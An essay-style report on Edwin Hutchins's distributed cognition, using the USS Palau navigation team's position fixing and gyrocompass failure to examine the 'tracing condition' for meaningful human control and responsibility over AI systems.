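# Distributed cognition in ship navigation and cockpits as a model for understanding AI systems

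## The question and the ideas it rests on

Distributed cognition is the view that a group of people with their instruments can remember, compute and carry out similar processes together, and that researchers should study those processes at the level of the group. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this view in the 1980s and 1990s, largely by watching navy navigation teams and airline crews at work.

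His best-known example is a large navy ship close to land. At the time of his fieldwork, the crew of such a ship had to plot its position on a chart every few minutes. According to Blomberg's summary in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the task took about five people. Two of them sighted landmarks and read off the directions, one wrote the figures in a log, and another drew the matching lines on the chart. The ship lay where the lines crossed. Each step was easy for the person who did it, and together the steps gave the position, but nobody aboard did the whole computation.

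In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recounts that he was aboard a US Navy ship in November 1980 to find out what the operators of its steam plant knew. He spent his last hours on the navigation bridge, where the navigation team caught his attention. When he began to study navigation in earnest in 1984, he was still thinking about the cognition of individuals. He concluded only after a first period at sea that the cognition he was watching was spread over the group.

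Two questions arise about any system of this kind. The first is whether describing the whole team, with its charts and telephones, as the thing that computes helps explain how the work gets done. The second is whether anyone is responsible for what the system does if many people each understand a part of it. The second question matters for artificial intelligence because one influential account of human control over autonomous machines requires at least one person who understands the machine, or is in a position to. The cases below are Hutchins's own studies, a space telescope that philosophers have argued about, a warship's collision, an airliner's crash, and two episodes from 2026 involving AI agents. This report uses them because in each one can ask who, or what, held which piece of the relevant information.

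### A larger unit of analysis

Classical cognitive science treats thinking as computation, in which a mind holds symbols and transforms them step by step. Hutchins applied this idea to crews and their instruments. He defined computation broadly as creating, transforming and passing on representations. A representation is anything people use to stand for a state of the world, such as a spoken bearing, a pencil line on a chart or a marker on a dial. The definition doesn't require a representation to be in a brain. On a ship, the crew read a landmark's direction through a telescopic sight, report it over a telephone line, write it in a log and draw it as a line on a chart, and the same terms describe each of these steps.

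Hutchins changed the unit of analysis, the thing whose cognition a researcher sets out to describe. The unit can be one person, a team, or a team with its instruments. Hutchins proposed to move its boundary "beyond the skin of the individual person" and to treat the navigation team as a cognitive and computational system. He added that this did not commit him to any particular theory of what happens inside each sailor's head, except that it forms part of the larger computation.

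The boundary of a cognitive system should depend on which elements work together in a process, wherever they are. In *Distributed Cognition*, a paper for human-computer interaction researchers, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) name three ways a process can be distributed: across the members of a group, between people and material things, and through time, when the product of earlier work changes a later task. A printed chart is an example of the third, because surveyors and mapmakers did part of the navigator's work long before the ship sailed.

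Groups may have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members. Hutchins compares this to the division of labour, which lets a group do physical work in ways quite different from those of its members working alone. In his computer simulations of communicating groups, more communication among the members did not always improve the result, which a psychologist could not discover by testing the members one at a time.

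*The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) analyses a more everyday example, the queue at a counter. The line records the order in which people arrived, so nobody has to memorise it. When a customer leaves the line, the record of that customer's place goes too. Each person still has to see the line as a queue and work out who is next, but the order is stored in the arrangement of people on the floor.

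In the same article, Hutchins describes distributed cognition as a way of looking at all cognition, including cognition inside a single brain, and says that any process can be seen as distributed in some way. No experiment could confirm or refute this perspective, "because the perspective itself makes no empirical claims". So calling a ship's bridge a distributed cognitive system is not yet a discovery about the bridge. Discoveries have to come from more specific hypotheses about which elements interact, how densely information flows between them, or what happens when one link fails. Whether the distributed view explains anything has to be judged case by case, by whether a description of the team reveals something that separate descriptions of its members would miss.

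### Computing, understanding and being responsible

Writing on such systems often runs three claims together:

- *Computing*: the system computes something that no member computes.
- *Understanding*: the system understands something that no member understands.
- *Responsibility*: someone is responsible for the outcome because understanding is spread over the system in this way.

The claim that the navigation team computes is the easiest to accept. The team plainly meets Hutchins's broad definition of computation, and some of his critics agree. Blomberg cites the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who regard what Hutchins studies as naturally occurring computation but not cognition. Blomberg also cites Robert Rupert, who grants that such systems may compute but sees no explanatory gain in calling them cognitive.

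A correct result from a series of simple steps does not prove understanding, whether the steps take place in one device or among five sailors with a chart. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies correctly and understands nothing about multiplication. Blomberg therefore separates the thesis that a team with its equipment computes from the thesis that it is a kind of agent, with its own memory, perception and reasoning. Hutchins did attribute perception, remembering and error detection to the navigation team, and Blomberg reports that Hutchins meant these words literally. Even so, a team can remember a bearing in this sense because somebody wrote it in a log, without understanding what the bearing implies for the ship's safety.

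To supply the missing argument, Blomberg tentatively suggests looking for representations that have a function in the system but represent nothing to any of its members. The navigation team's bearings and pencil lines do not fit that description, since some sailor reads and understands each of them. A simpler account is that the members understand their own parts and the sailor at the chart understands the result. The philosopher Ronald Giere takes roughly this view. He counts the team as a cognitive system but holds that only one or a few of its members know the ship's position.

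It is easy to slide from a claim about where a computation takes place to a claim about intelligence in general. *Channels and Substrates* (2026), a paper on interactive data analysis that recommends Hutchins's approach to designers of AI tools, places the intelligence of his navigators "in the system, not in the individuals". This is defensible as a description of where the ship's position was computed, but as a claim about intelligence in general it denies the sailors' understanding of what they were doing, which Hutchins's evidence does not call into question. Hutchins argued that the group has properties that differ from its members' properties, which is compatible with the members being highly skilled.

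Even if a team understands more than any of its members, it does not follow that anyone is responsible for the outcome. Suppose two doctors treat the same patient. One knows that the patient takes a blood thinner, and the other knows that a certain painkiller is dangerous in combination with it. Together they know enough to foresee the harm, but neither can foresee it alone, so their combined knowledge is no reason to blame either doctor if the patient is harmed. A hospital manager who knew for years that the two departments kept separate records and did nothing may well be to blame, but because of what that manager knew and failed to do, rather than because the medical knowledge was divided between the doctors. The fact that both doctors contributed to the treatment is not enough to blame them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal responsibility,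 which concerns what brought an event about, from whether a person is properly accountable for it.

### The tracing condition

The account of human control that makes understanding central comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments had asked for "meaningful human control" over the use of force without settling what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a philosophical theory with two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities, its effects and their own accountability for them.

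Tracing is a familiar idea in moral philosophy. A driver too drunk to control a car is responsible for the crash because they earlier chose to drink. That example involves one person, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to many people and to machines. To do so, they adapt a requirement from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a responsible agent must have accepted her way of making decisions as her own. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

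They first say loosely that one should be able to trace what the system does to sound moral understanding on the part of "one or more relevant human persons" among its designers and users. More specifically, they mean that there is "at least one human agent" who (a) "understands or is in the position to understand" what the system can do and its possible effects, and (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that those effects and their own role may give other people good grounds to react to them morally, for instance with blame.

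The opening phrase, "on the part of one or more persons", is ambiguous. On the distributed reading, several people can have the required understanding together, as a couple can own a house together by each holding half. On the single-person reading, one person must have all of it, just as "one or more people in the room are left-handed" is true only if at least one of them is left-handed. The gloss requires the single-person reading, because a single agent is the subject of both (a) and (b).

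Later in the article, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven lean towards the single-person reading. They restate the condition so that one agent must meet (a) and (b) "at the same time", and they describe a case that fails it. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will decide how to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Although every element of the required understanding is present somewhere in the organisation, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can properly answer.

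This example is a strong objection to separating the people who know the machine from the people who accept accountability for it. It is a weaker objection to dividing only the technical understanding. Suppose three engineers each fully understand one third of a machine and accept accountability for the whole. All three then satisfy part (b), and only the technical understanding in (a) is divided among them. Read strictly, the wording "at least one human agent" still rules this out, but the weapon case was troubling because those who knew did not feel concerned, and that problem is absent here.

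Most restatements keep the strict form. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) requires that at least one human involved in the system's life cycle meet both parts. Veluwenkamp (2022) requires at least one human agent to be involved in the system's design or use, have the right mental and physical capacities for the role, and be aware of the role and its responsibility. But plural wording also recurs. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state the condition for "at least one relevant human agent" and then explain it in terms of "this relevant person or persons". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the idea to scientific research, requires that one or more scientists be able to trace how an item of research works. None of these phrases makes clear whether the people may divide the understanding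 among themselves.

An example from the original article best supports the distributed reading. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that makes them swerve when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. Before taking charge of such a cockpit, a pilot has a duty to check whether it will allow them to do what they ought to do, or to have others inspect it for them. Either way, the pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. If the pilot did everything one could ask and the system failed because of an earlier fault, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say, the responsibility may lie with those other people, including designers who did not properly understand the system. The technical understanding of an airliner is therefore spread over many people, but that alone does not put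 the aircraft beyond human control, because particular people are still responsible for particular failures.

The words "in the position to" soften the condition further. A person need not have the understanding at the time of the accident, or ever, provided that they could have acquired it. The discussion of military commanders shows that they must have had a real opportunity to do so, with the training and time to use it. Without that requirement almost anyone would qualify, since most people could learn almost anything given enough years. A general about to deploy an autonomous weapon would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that an enemy could take it over, the training of its operators and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refuse to assume that generals can do this merely because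 official procedures require it.

In that sense, the phrase brings the two readings closer together. A captain who can question a competent specialist and follow the answers can understand a ship that no single person aboard understands completely. The readings diverge again when the specialist is ashore or the captain has only ten seconds to decide.

The choice of reading reflects a disagreement about what the condition is for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing should not only supply somebody to blame but also ensure that there are always individuals able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome. This favours the single-person reading, because a person who sees both that the machine will fail and that they will be responsible has a strong reason to stop it, while people who each understand only part of the situation may wait for one another to act. But for an airlior a large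 piece of software, such a person may not exist, and a condition that nobody can meet would class much ordinary, well-run technology as out of control.

### Blame, answerability and office

Rudy-Hiller (2022) explains in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* that philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had enough control over the action, and must have met an epistemic condition, which concerns what a person must know, or should have known, to be responsible for an outcome. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest, with no reason to suspect the guest's allergy, does not meet the epistemic condition. The two conditions interact when people supervise machines. Veluwenkamp describes a human who must approve or reject a system's recommendations but gets too little information to assess them. That person can press the button but lacks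 the knowledge that would make it fair to hold them responsible for the decision.

Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an outcome because of what one did, knew or should have known. If the guest mentioned the allergy on the telephone and the host forgot to read the label, the host is blameworthy. But "should have known" is contested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a view, known as volitionism or strong internalism, that ties blameworthiness so closely to awareness of wrongdoing that people would have to revise most of their everyday judgments of blame. On this view, the forgetful host might not be blameworthy. The question matters for organisations because accidents there often follow from things that someone could have found out but did not.

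To be answerable for an outcome is to owe others an explanation and a response, whether or not one is to blame. A woman whose well-trained dog bolts at a thunderclap and knocks over a cyclist may not have been negligent, but she still owes the cyclist an explanation and some help. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) base their account of responsibility for AI agents on a strict form of this idea. (An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools, such as running programs or browsing.) They imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She cannot review each action without losing the benefit of having the agent. In their view, she is answerable for what it does regardless of fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier, when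 she set its rules and limits.

Responsibility by office is responsibility a person has because they hold a post, such as captain, regardless of what they knew. If a pupil gets lost on a school trip, the head teacher has to answer to the parents even if she was at her desk at the time, though her absence may be a good reply to an accusation of carelessness. Posts also carry forward-looking duties, such as a lawyer's duties to a client. Baum and colleagues connect these duties to responsibility after the fact. An agent's principal fulfils a duty of the role by setting the agent's rules with care, and afterwards the principal's responsibility takes the form of answerability.

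Of these kinds of responsibility, only blameworthiness depends directly on the epistemic condition. If understanding of a system is so scattered that no one could have foreseen an accident, the case for blaming anyone becomes weak, but a captain may still hold the office and owe an explanation. Even so, appointing somebody to answer for each system may not be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a recognised post, with its duties, helps to make a person a legitimate target of responsibility. They also warn that holding someone legally responsible who lacked the necessary control and knowledge may be unfair to that person and hard to enforce in court.

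## Fixing a ship's position on the USS Palau

*Cognition in the Wild* centres on an amphibious helicopter transport that Hutchins calls the USS *Palau*. The ship's name and the names of all the sailors in the book are pseudonyms. Ethnographers commonly disguise the people they study, and these sailors needed it. For example, one chief made scornful remarks about the brain of a Marine major, which Charles Bazerman quotes in *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of separately signed reviews of the book.

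Hutchins did the fieldwork while working as a civilian psychologist at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, a job that let him choose his subject and helped him get aboard ships. He already knew how to navigate from racing yachts. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) report watching navigators, some working alone and some in teams, during real operations on several ships. They took notes every time, made extensive sound recordings aboard two ships, and recorded sound and video aboard another. The conversations in Hutchins's book are transcripts of such recordings.

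The evidence is detailed but narrow, since it comes from a few ships of one navy in one period. *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on a forum for professional mariners, offers some independent support. One contributor recalls seeing the work done just this way on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. They add that a second team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and a backup in case visibility suddenly dropped.

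### The team and the fix cycle

Most of the time, one person navigates a large ship alone. When the ship enters or leaves port, or has little room to manoeuvre, the work can become too much for one person and a team takes over. Bazerman describes a team of up to ten people who usually fix the ship's position every three minutes. (The figure of about five, which Blomberg gives, fits the people who handle the bearings and the chart.)

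Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship, where they can see the shore. Inside the pilothouse, the bearing recorder keeps a log and the plotter works at the chart. Another sailor operates the depth sounder. The navigator and an assistant supervise the team and interpret the results. The conning officer uses the results to direct the ship's movements.

In *Friends at last*, a philosophical paper on Hutchins's approach, Toon (2014) describes how a fix cycle begins. The plotter and the recorder choose suitable landmarks, normally three, and pass their names to the bearing takers. The bearing taker has to match each name to a tower or tank on the shore, and the plotter has to match it to a symbol on the chart.

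When the signal comes over the telephone circuit, the bearing taker looks at the landmark through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a hairline and a compass scale. The ship's gyrocompass keeps the scale lined up with north. The bearing taker puts the hairline on the landmark, which converts the landmark's direction into the point where the hairline crosses the scale. The bearing taker then reads that point as a three-digit number, the landmark's bearing in degrees clockwise from north.

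The bearing taker speaks the digits into the telephone. Speech lasts only a moment, so the recorder writes the number in the bearing log and repeats it aloud for the plotter. Toon reports that Hutchins describes the log in computer engineering terms, as a memory, a buffer and a filter. It is a memory because the number stays on the page. It is a buffer because the plotter can pick up the number when ready, even if the bearing taker called it out while the plotter was busy. It is a filter because it removes the uneven timing of the incoming bearings before they reach the plotter.

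The plotter then turns the digits back into a direction, which on the *Palau* was done with a hoey, a protractor with a long arm. The plotter sets the arm to the bearing, lays the tool on the chart so that the arm passes through the printed landmark, and draws a pencil line along it. The ship must be somewhere on this line, called a line of position. The other two bearings give two more lines, and the fix is where all three meet, though in practice they enclose a small triangle.

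Meanwhile, the depth-sounder operator measures and records the water depth under the ship. The depth is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the bearings. If the chart shows a deep channel at the fix and the sounder shows shallow water, something is wrong. The plotter then projects the ship's course ahead from the new fix, and the cycle starts again.

The tools a navigator uses change the work of finding the ship's speed. In the encyclopedia article *Cognition, Distributed* (2001), Hutchins considers a ship that has covered 1,500 yards in three minutes. Most people would work out the speed with pencil and paper, but an experienced navigator sees at once that it is 15 knots, because the number of hundreds of yards covered in three minutes equals the speed in knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards.

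To find the speed of a ship that has traveled 4,000 yards in seven minutes, the navigator would use a nomogram, a sheet with three logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. A straight edge laid across the known distance and time crosses the third scale at the answer, about 17 knots. The nomogram replaces algebra with lining up a straight edge and reading a scale, which people do well. A researcher who tested only the navigator's algebra would learn little about how fast the navigator can find the ship's speed, so the person with the tool is a more informative unit of analysis here than the person alone.

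An order can also change what the team computes. In an episode that Toon takes from the book, Chief Richards tells a sailor named Smith to watch the depth sounder and report when the water is less than 20 fathoms (about 37 metres) deep. Hutchins compares Smith to a daemon, a computer program that waits for a certain condition and then acts. The chief's order adds an alarm to the system. The comparison helps explain why rank matters to the computation, because the chain of command determines who can add an alarm and who will receive it.

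Hutchins borrowed the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, how it represents the problem, and what physically carries out the steps. On the *Palau*, the problem is to find the one point that satisfies several constraints, each of which places the ship somewhere on a line. The crew represents the constraints with bearings and pencil lines, and the sailors and their tools carry out the steps. Traditional navigators in Micronesia solve the same problem with different representations. They treat the canoe as stationary while the sea and islands move past it, and track their progress by the changing bearing of a reference island.

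Toon argues that the claim about distribution concerns only the last of Marr's levels, the one at which people and tools carry out the steps. The claim explains how the crew gets a position from three sightings, but not why Western navigators came to use charts and degrees while Micronesians did not. Hutchins turned to the history of navigation to answer that. This limits what the distributed view can explain, but it doesn't undermine the account of the fix cycle.

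### A worked position

On an example chart, distances are in nautical miles, with x increasing to the east and y to the north. The three landmarks might be a lighthouse, a water tank and a church tower.

| Landmark | Position | Reported bearing | Line of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | (0, 0) | 315° | y = −x |
| Water tank | (4, 0) | 045° | y = x − 4 |
| Church tower | (2, 3) | 000° | x = 2 |

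A bearing of 315 degrees means the lighthouse is north-west of the ship, so the ship is south-east of the lighthouse. In general, if a landmark at (a, b) has bearing θ, the ship is at (a − d sin θ, b − d cos θ), where d is the distance between them. The bearing taker measures θ but not d, so a single bearing places the ship on a line rather than at a point.

The first two lines meet where −x = x − 4, so x = 2 and y = −2. The church tower's line, x = 2, passes through the same point. The ship is therefore at (2, −2), five miles due south of the tower.

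Suppose the bearing taker reports 003 for the tower instead of 000. The line through the tower tilts by 3 degrees and, five miles from the tower, misses the ship's position by 5 × sin 3°, or 0.26 nautical miles. That is nearly 500 metres, which could put a ship on the wrong side of a channel. The three lines now enclose a triangle instead of meeting at a point. Its corners are at about (2, −2), (1.75, −1.75) and (1.72, −2.28), and its longest side is about half a mile.

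The bearing taker could hardly notice this error, because 003 is an ordinary bearing and the bearing taker has neither the other two bearings nor the chart. The recorder has all three numbers in the log, but 315, 045 and 003 do not look inconsistent until the plotter draws them as lines on the chart.

It also takes three lines to expose a bad bearing. If the team had used only the lighthouse and the tower, the two lines would have crossed at (1.75, −1.75), about a third of a mile from the ship, with no sign of an error. In discussing the procedure's design, Seifert and Hutchins likewise point out that two lines are enough to give a position, but that navigators always use three, and that a large triangle exposes a bad bearing.

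The triangle doesn't show which bearing is wrong. The same three lines would appear if the tower's bearing were off by 3 degrees, the tank's by about 7 or the lighthouse's by about 8. The plotter has to ask for another sighting, or compare the possible positions with the depth and the ship's expected position. A small triangle doesn't guarantee an accurate fix either, since two wrong bearings can happen to cross the third line at the same wrong point.

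### Overlapping knowledge

Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high error rates in teams that all did their job satisfactorily. The finished positions didn't reveal this, because the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. They could do so partly because of the geometry of the three lines and partly because of how sailors learn the work.

To catch someone else's mistake, a person must be able to see or hear it, know what should have happened, and be paying attention. It also helps to think about the work in a way that makes the mistake apparent. A bearing taker can treat a bearing as three digits to read off a dial, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction on the chart, so the plotter notices errors that the bearing taker misses.

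New sailors start with the simplest posts, such as taking bearings, and move up to recording and plotting as they gain skill. Information follows the same path, from the sights to the log to the chart. A junior sailor's errors therefore reach people who once did that job and know how it goes wrong. Seifert and Hutchins add that nobody seems to have designed the system this way, and that it could be different. A ship that recruited trained plotters straight from school would have the same posts and tools, but its plotters would know less about how bearings go wrong.

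Knowing a junior sailor's job helps a senior sailor understand the junior's mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice who had to work out at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. The ship was already west of the harbour entrance. The novice measured how far it could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the entrance. A more experienced quartermaster, watching him, pointed out that if the ship sailed west all the way to that mark, it would not be back by 1600.

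Suppose the ship makes 10 knots and is 10 miles from the entrance. The novice's mark is 40 miles from the entrance, so the ship would reach it at 1500 and get back at 1900. The correct method is to set aside the hour needed to return from the present position, halve the remaining three hours, and sail west for an hour and a half. The ship then turns back 25 miles from the entrance and arrives on time. The novice used the right tools to answer a different question, which was how far the ship can go in four hours. Someone who recognises this can explain the mistake instead of just giving the answer.

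Because the team works in the open, others present can also learn from a correction. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, explains his term "horizon of observation", the part of the others' work that a team member can see or hear. Open tools such as a shared chart widen this horizon. The summary also reports that sailors often help with one another's tasks, so the real division of labour is quite different from the official one. Hutchins concluded that this overlap makes the team "very robust in the face of individual component failure".

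This robustness may weaken just when the ship most needs it, because a heavy workload leads people to make more errors and leaves them less time to notice each other's. Corrections can also be poor. A busy plotter may only have time to complain about a bearing, so the bearing taker learns that something is wrong but not how to fix it.

Newer equipment may also weaken the overlap. According to *Piloting*, a chapter of the standard manual *The American Practical Navigator*, a navigator with an electronic chart system can reasonably just monitor the ship's progress on it. If sailors no longer take and plot bearings in junior posts, they may reach senior posts without having done the work that taught earlier navigators how a fix goes wrong.

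### Who knows where the ship is

The team divides the work of fixing the position, but the plotter, the navigator and the assistant all see the finished fix. They also largely understand the method, because they have done the earlier jobs themselves. Bazerman grants that the senior sailors may understand everyone's work, but adds that nobody is aware of everything happening at any one moment. This is a much weaker claim than that nobody understands how the team finds its position, since a sailor can understand the whole method without knowing what every teammate is doing at that moment.

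In the same review symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour draws a more radical conclusion from the book. He takes Hutchins to have shown that cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals, and that it consists of representations moving through various media, coordinated by "a very lightly equipped human subject". That phrase describes a bearing taker calling out digits fairly well, but it describes the plotter poorly. The research on errors is also evidence against Latour's view, because the team catches errors by drawing on the extensive knowledge its senior members have in their heads.

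Toon's discussion suggests another reason for caution. Calling a process computation assumes that its steps represent something, and the analysis of the fix cycle doesn't explain why they do. On the *Palau*, they do partly because people know what the marks mean. The digits 315 can guide the ship because the plotter takes them as the direction of a particular lighthouse. If nobody could read the chart this way, the pencil lines would be no use to the conning officer.

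One person can also understand the whole job. Navy ships usually have a single navigator on duty in open water, and civilian ships often manage with one near land. According to *Piloting*, the civilian navigator must often both take the bearings and plot them, and may not write them down at all. The *Palau* uses a team near land because the work there must be done too quickly, and in too many places, for one person. Nobody on the ship does the whole computation during a fix, but the navigator could in principle do every part of it if there were enough time and the ship stood still.

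The navigator of the *Palau* understands what the team can do and how a bad fix could affect the ship, and the navigator's post includes answering for the team's work. In its ordinary routine, the *Palau* therefore seems to satisfy the tracing condition even on the single-person reading, which requires one person to have all the necessary understanding. The case shows that a team can divide its computation among many people without dividing the understanding needed for control in the same way.

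Seifert and Hutchins observed that each member of the team seemed to take responsibility for every part of the work he could contribute to, as well as for his own job. This bears on the worry that people who each understand only part of a situation may wait for one another to act. However, the team members could share responsibility this way because their knowledge overlapped, so the observation is weak evidence that people would do the same in a system where each knows only one part.

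If a wrong fix put the ship in danger, blame would depend on what each sailor could have noticed. A bearing taker who reported 003 instead of 000 would have made a small slip with no easy way to discover it. A plotter who saw a triangle half a mile wide and ignored it would be easier to blame, because the triangle was clear evidence of a problem. The records might not show who did what. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short University of St Andrews study based on Hutchins's book, points out that a reading can be traced to a post, but if sailors have swapped tasks, only they know who took it.

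### The same people, arranged differently

Hutchins claims that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members. The most direct test of this claim would keep the people the same and change only how they work together. If the team's performance changed, knowledge of the individuals alone could not have been enough to predict it.

Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others do the computing but does none of it. Seifert and Hutchins describe a trade-off in which the team may make fewer errors, but also catch fewer of them, if the evaluator takes over one of the working posts instead.

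Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that in 1,000 fixes the team makes 60 errors when the evaluator has a working post, and catches 80 per cent of them, so 12 get through. When the evaluator only watches, the team makes 100 errors but catches 95 per cent, so 5 get through and the ship's positions are more accurate despite the extra mistakes. If watching raised the detection rate only to 85 per cent, however, 15 errors would get through, and the ship would do better to give the evaluator a working post. Seifert and Hutchins present the trade-off as a possibility and don't claim to have measured it.

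They also suggest changing the bearing takers' display. It showed only part of the compass scale, which encouraged them to read numbers without thinking of directions. A display of the full circle might remind them where each bearing points, so that they could catch an implausible one themselves. Fewer errors might then reach the chart, even with the same sailors and training.

Hutchins tested the effect of organisation more directly in computer simulations. He built communities of small artificial neural networks that interpreted evidence and influenced one another. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), a blog post, quotes his account of restarting the same community several times, each time increasing the networks' influence on one another. The networks moved quickly in groups towards one interpretation or another, and then responded only a little to new evidence.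 Hutchins concluded that a group mind of closely connected members could be more prone than any individual mind to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The simulations controlled conditions that nobody could control on a ship's bridge. However, the networks are far simpler than sailors, so the results show that such an effect is possible, but not how strong it is in real crews.

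Hutchins's claim is sound if it means that nobody can predict how well a team will perform from its members' individual abilities without knowing how they work together. The claim involves nothing mysterious. A researcher who knew how often each sailor makes mistakes, how well each notices other people's mistakes and how the posts are arranged could calculate how many errors would get through, as in the evaluator example. But the researcher would need to know how the sailors behave when they can overhear one another, read the same chart and interrupt, and tests of each sailor alone would not reveal this.

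A harder test came when the *Palau*'s gyrocompass failed and the same sailors had to divide the work in a new way. Hutchins (1991) argued in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did.

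## Navigating the Palau after its gyrocompass failed

The gyrocompass failed as the *Palau* was returning to San Diego after several days at sea. Hutchins opens *Cognition in the Wild* with the ship in the narrow channel at the harbour entrance, making about 10 knots. A junior officer was directing the steering under the navigator's supervision, and the captain was watching from his chair in the pilothouse. Morale was low after two frustrating hours of engineering drills. Then the engineering plant broke down and the ship lost power.

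The breakdown that stopped the Palau's engines also disabled its gyrocompass. A ship of that size keeps moving long after its engines stop, so the crew still needed a position every few minutes, in a channel that left little room for error. Until the ship was safely at anchor, the navigation team had to do by arithmetic what the gyrocompass had done for them. Hutchins studied how they came to divide up the work.

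### What the gyrocompass had been doing

Bearing takers normally read a landmark's direction relative to north, but without the gyrocompass they can only measure it relative to the ship's bow. Indicator Loops' *USCG Cable Ship Pequot*, a page about a Coast Guard vessel, describes sighting stands that allowed both kinds of reading. Electrical signals from the main gyrocompass turned a compass card on each stand, and a fixed outer ring gave bearings relative to the ship.

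A relative bearing is no use on the chart until somebody works out which way the ship is pointing. A magnetic compass shows this, but with two errors that the team has to correct:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

| Term | Meaning | Usual source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative bearing | Direction of the landmark, clockwise from the bow | Bearing taker | 40° |
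| Compass heading | Direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass | Magnetic compass | 350° |
| Deviation | Error caused by the ship's own metal and equipment, which changes with the heading | Table made for the ship | 2° east |
| Variation | Angle between magnetic north and true north in that area | Chart | 14° east |

Easterly errors count as positive and westerly ones as negative. In the example, 40 + 350 + 2 + 14 = 406. This is more than a full circle, so the navigator subtracts 360 and gets a true bearing of 046.

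The sum is easy, but someone in a hurry may get a sign wrong. Subtracting the variation instead of adding it gives 018, which is off by 28 degrees, twice the correction. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Sperry Gyroscopic Compass Naval Vessels* (1911), an article written when gyrocompasses were new, calls correcting for compass error "always a disconcerting operation" and warns of this mistake. It also notes that alarms, searchlights and telephones disturb a nearby magnetic compass, and that gunfire throws it off further. The figure in the deviation table may therefore be wrong when the crew needs it.

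The *Palau*'s team had to correct for deviation and variation themselves, but some instruments can do this arithmetic. A sailor can set the dial on one older kind of sighting device to allow for both errors, and every bearing then reads true as long as the ship stays exactly on its heading. According to *Chapter 8 Compasses*, part of *The American Practical Navigator*, magnetic flux gate compasses correct for both errors automatically and give the true heading directly.

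### Why the order of adding matters

The team can add the four numbers in any order and get the same total, but some orders take less work. Adding all four separately for each of the three bearings in a fix takes three additions per bearing, or nine in all.

However, the compass heading, deviation and variation are the same for all three bearings if the ship holds its course. The team can add them once to get the ship's true heading: 350 + 2 + 14 = 366, or 006 after subtracting 360. Adding 006 to relative bearings of 040, 110 and 300 then gives true bearings of 046, 116 and 306. The whole fix takes five additions, two for the heading and one for each bearing.

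There are 15 ways to group four numbers when adding them two at a time, ignoring left and right. They differ in how much of the work the team can reuse:

| Grouping | Number of ways | Additions for three bearings |
|---|---|---|
| The relative bearing is in the first sum, and the others join one by one | 6 | 9 |
| Two of the other numbers form a sum of their own, which the team can reuse | 6 | 7 |
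| All three other numbers form a sum, and the relative bearing comes last | 3 | 5 |

Two people sharing the work have more possibilities, because either could do each of the three additions. That makes 8 ways to assign the work for each of the 15 groupings, or 120 arrangements altogether. They also have to decide what to write down and who will ask for the compass heading. These counts illustrate how many arrangements were open to the recorder and the plotter, but don't establish which one they used.

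The shortcut works only if the heading used is the ship's heading at the moment the landmark was sighted. If the ship is swinging by one degree a second and someone reads the compass four seconds after the sighting, the calculated true bearing will be wrong by 4 degrees. For a landmark two nautical miles away, this moves the line of position by 2 × sin 4°, or 0.14 nautical miles (about 260 metres). With three landmarks and only two bearing takers, one of them also has to take two sightings in succession, and the heading may change between them. A sailor who has been told to add 006, but doesn't know that this number depends on the heading, may keep using it during a turn instead of asking for the new heading.

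### From search to routine

The team settled into a stable way of working after what Hutchins describes as "a rather chaotic search" among computational arrangements (which numbers to combine, and in what order) and social ones (who combines them). The two kinds of arrangement are hard to separate on a ship's bridge, because a sailor can add only the numbers they have been given and may pass a partial sum to someone else to finish.

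Hutchins argues that the team's division of the mental work came from individuals adapting to whatever their own task seemed to demand at that moment, although some of the team's response seemed to come from conscious reflection. He says it can be quite misleading to assume, as people usually do, that a new way of organising work comes from a designer or from workers thinking about how to improve it.

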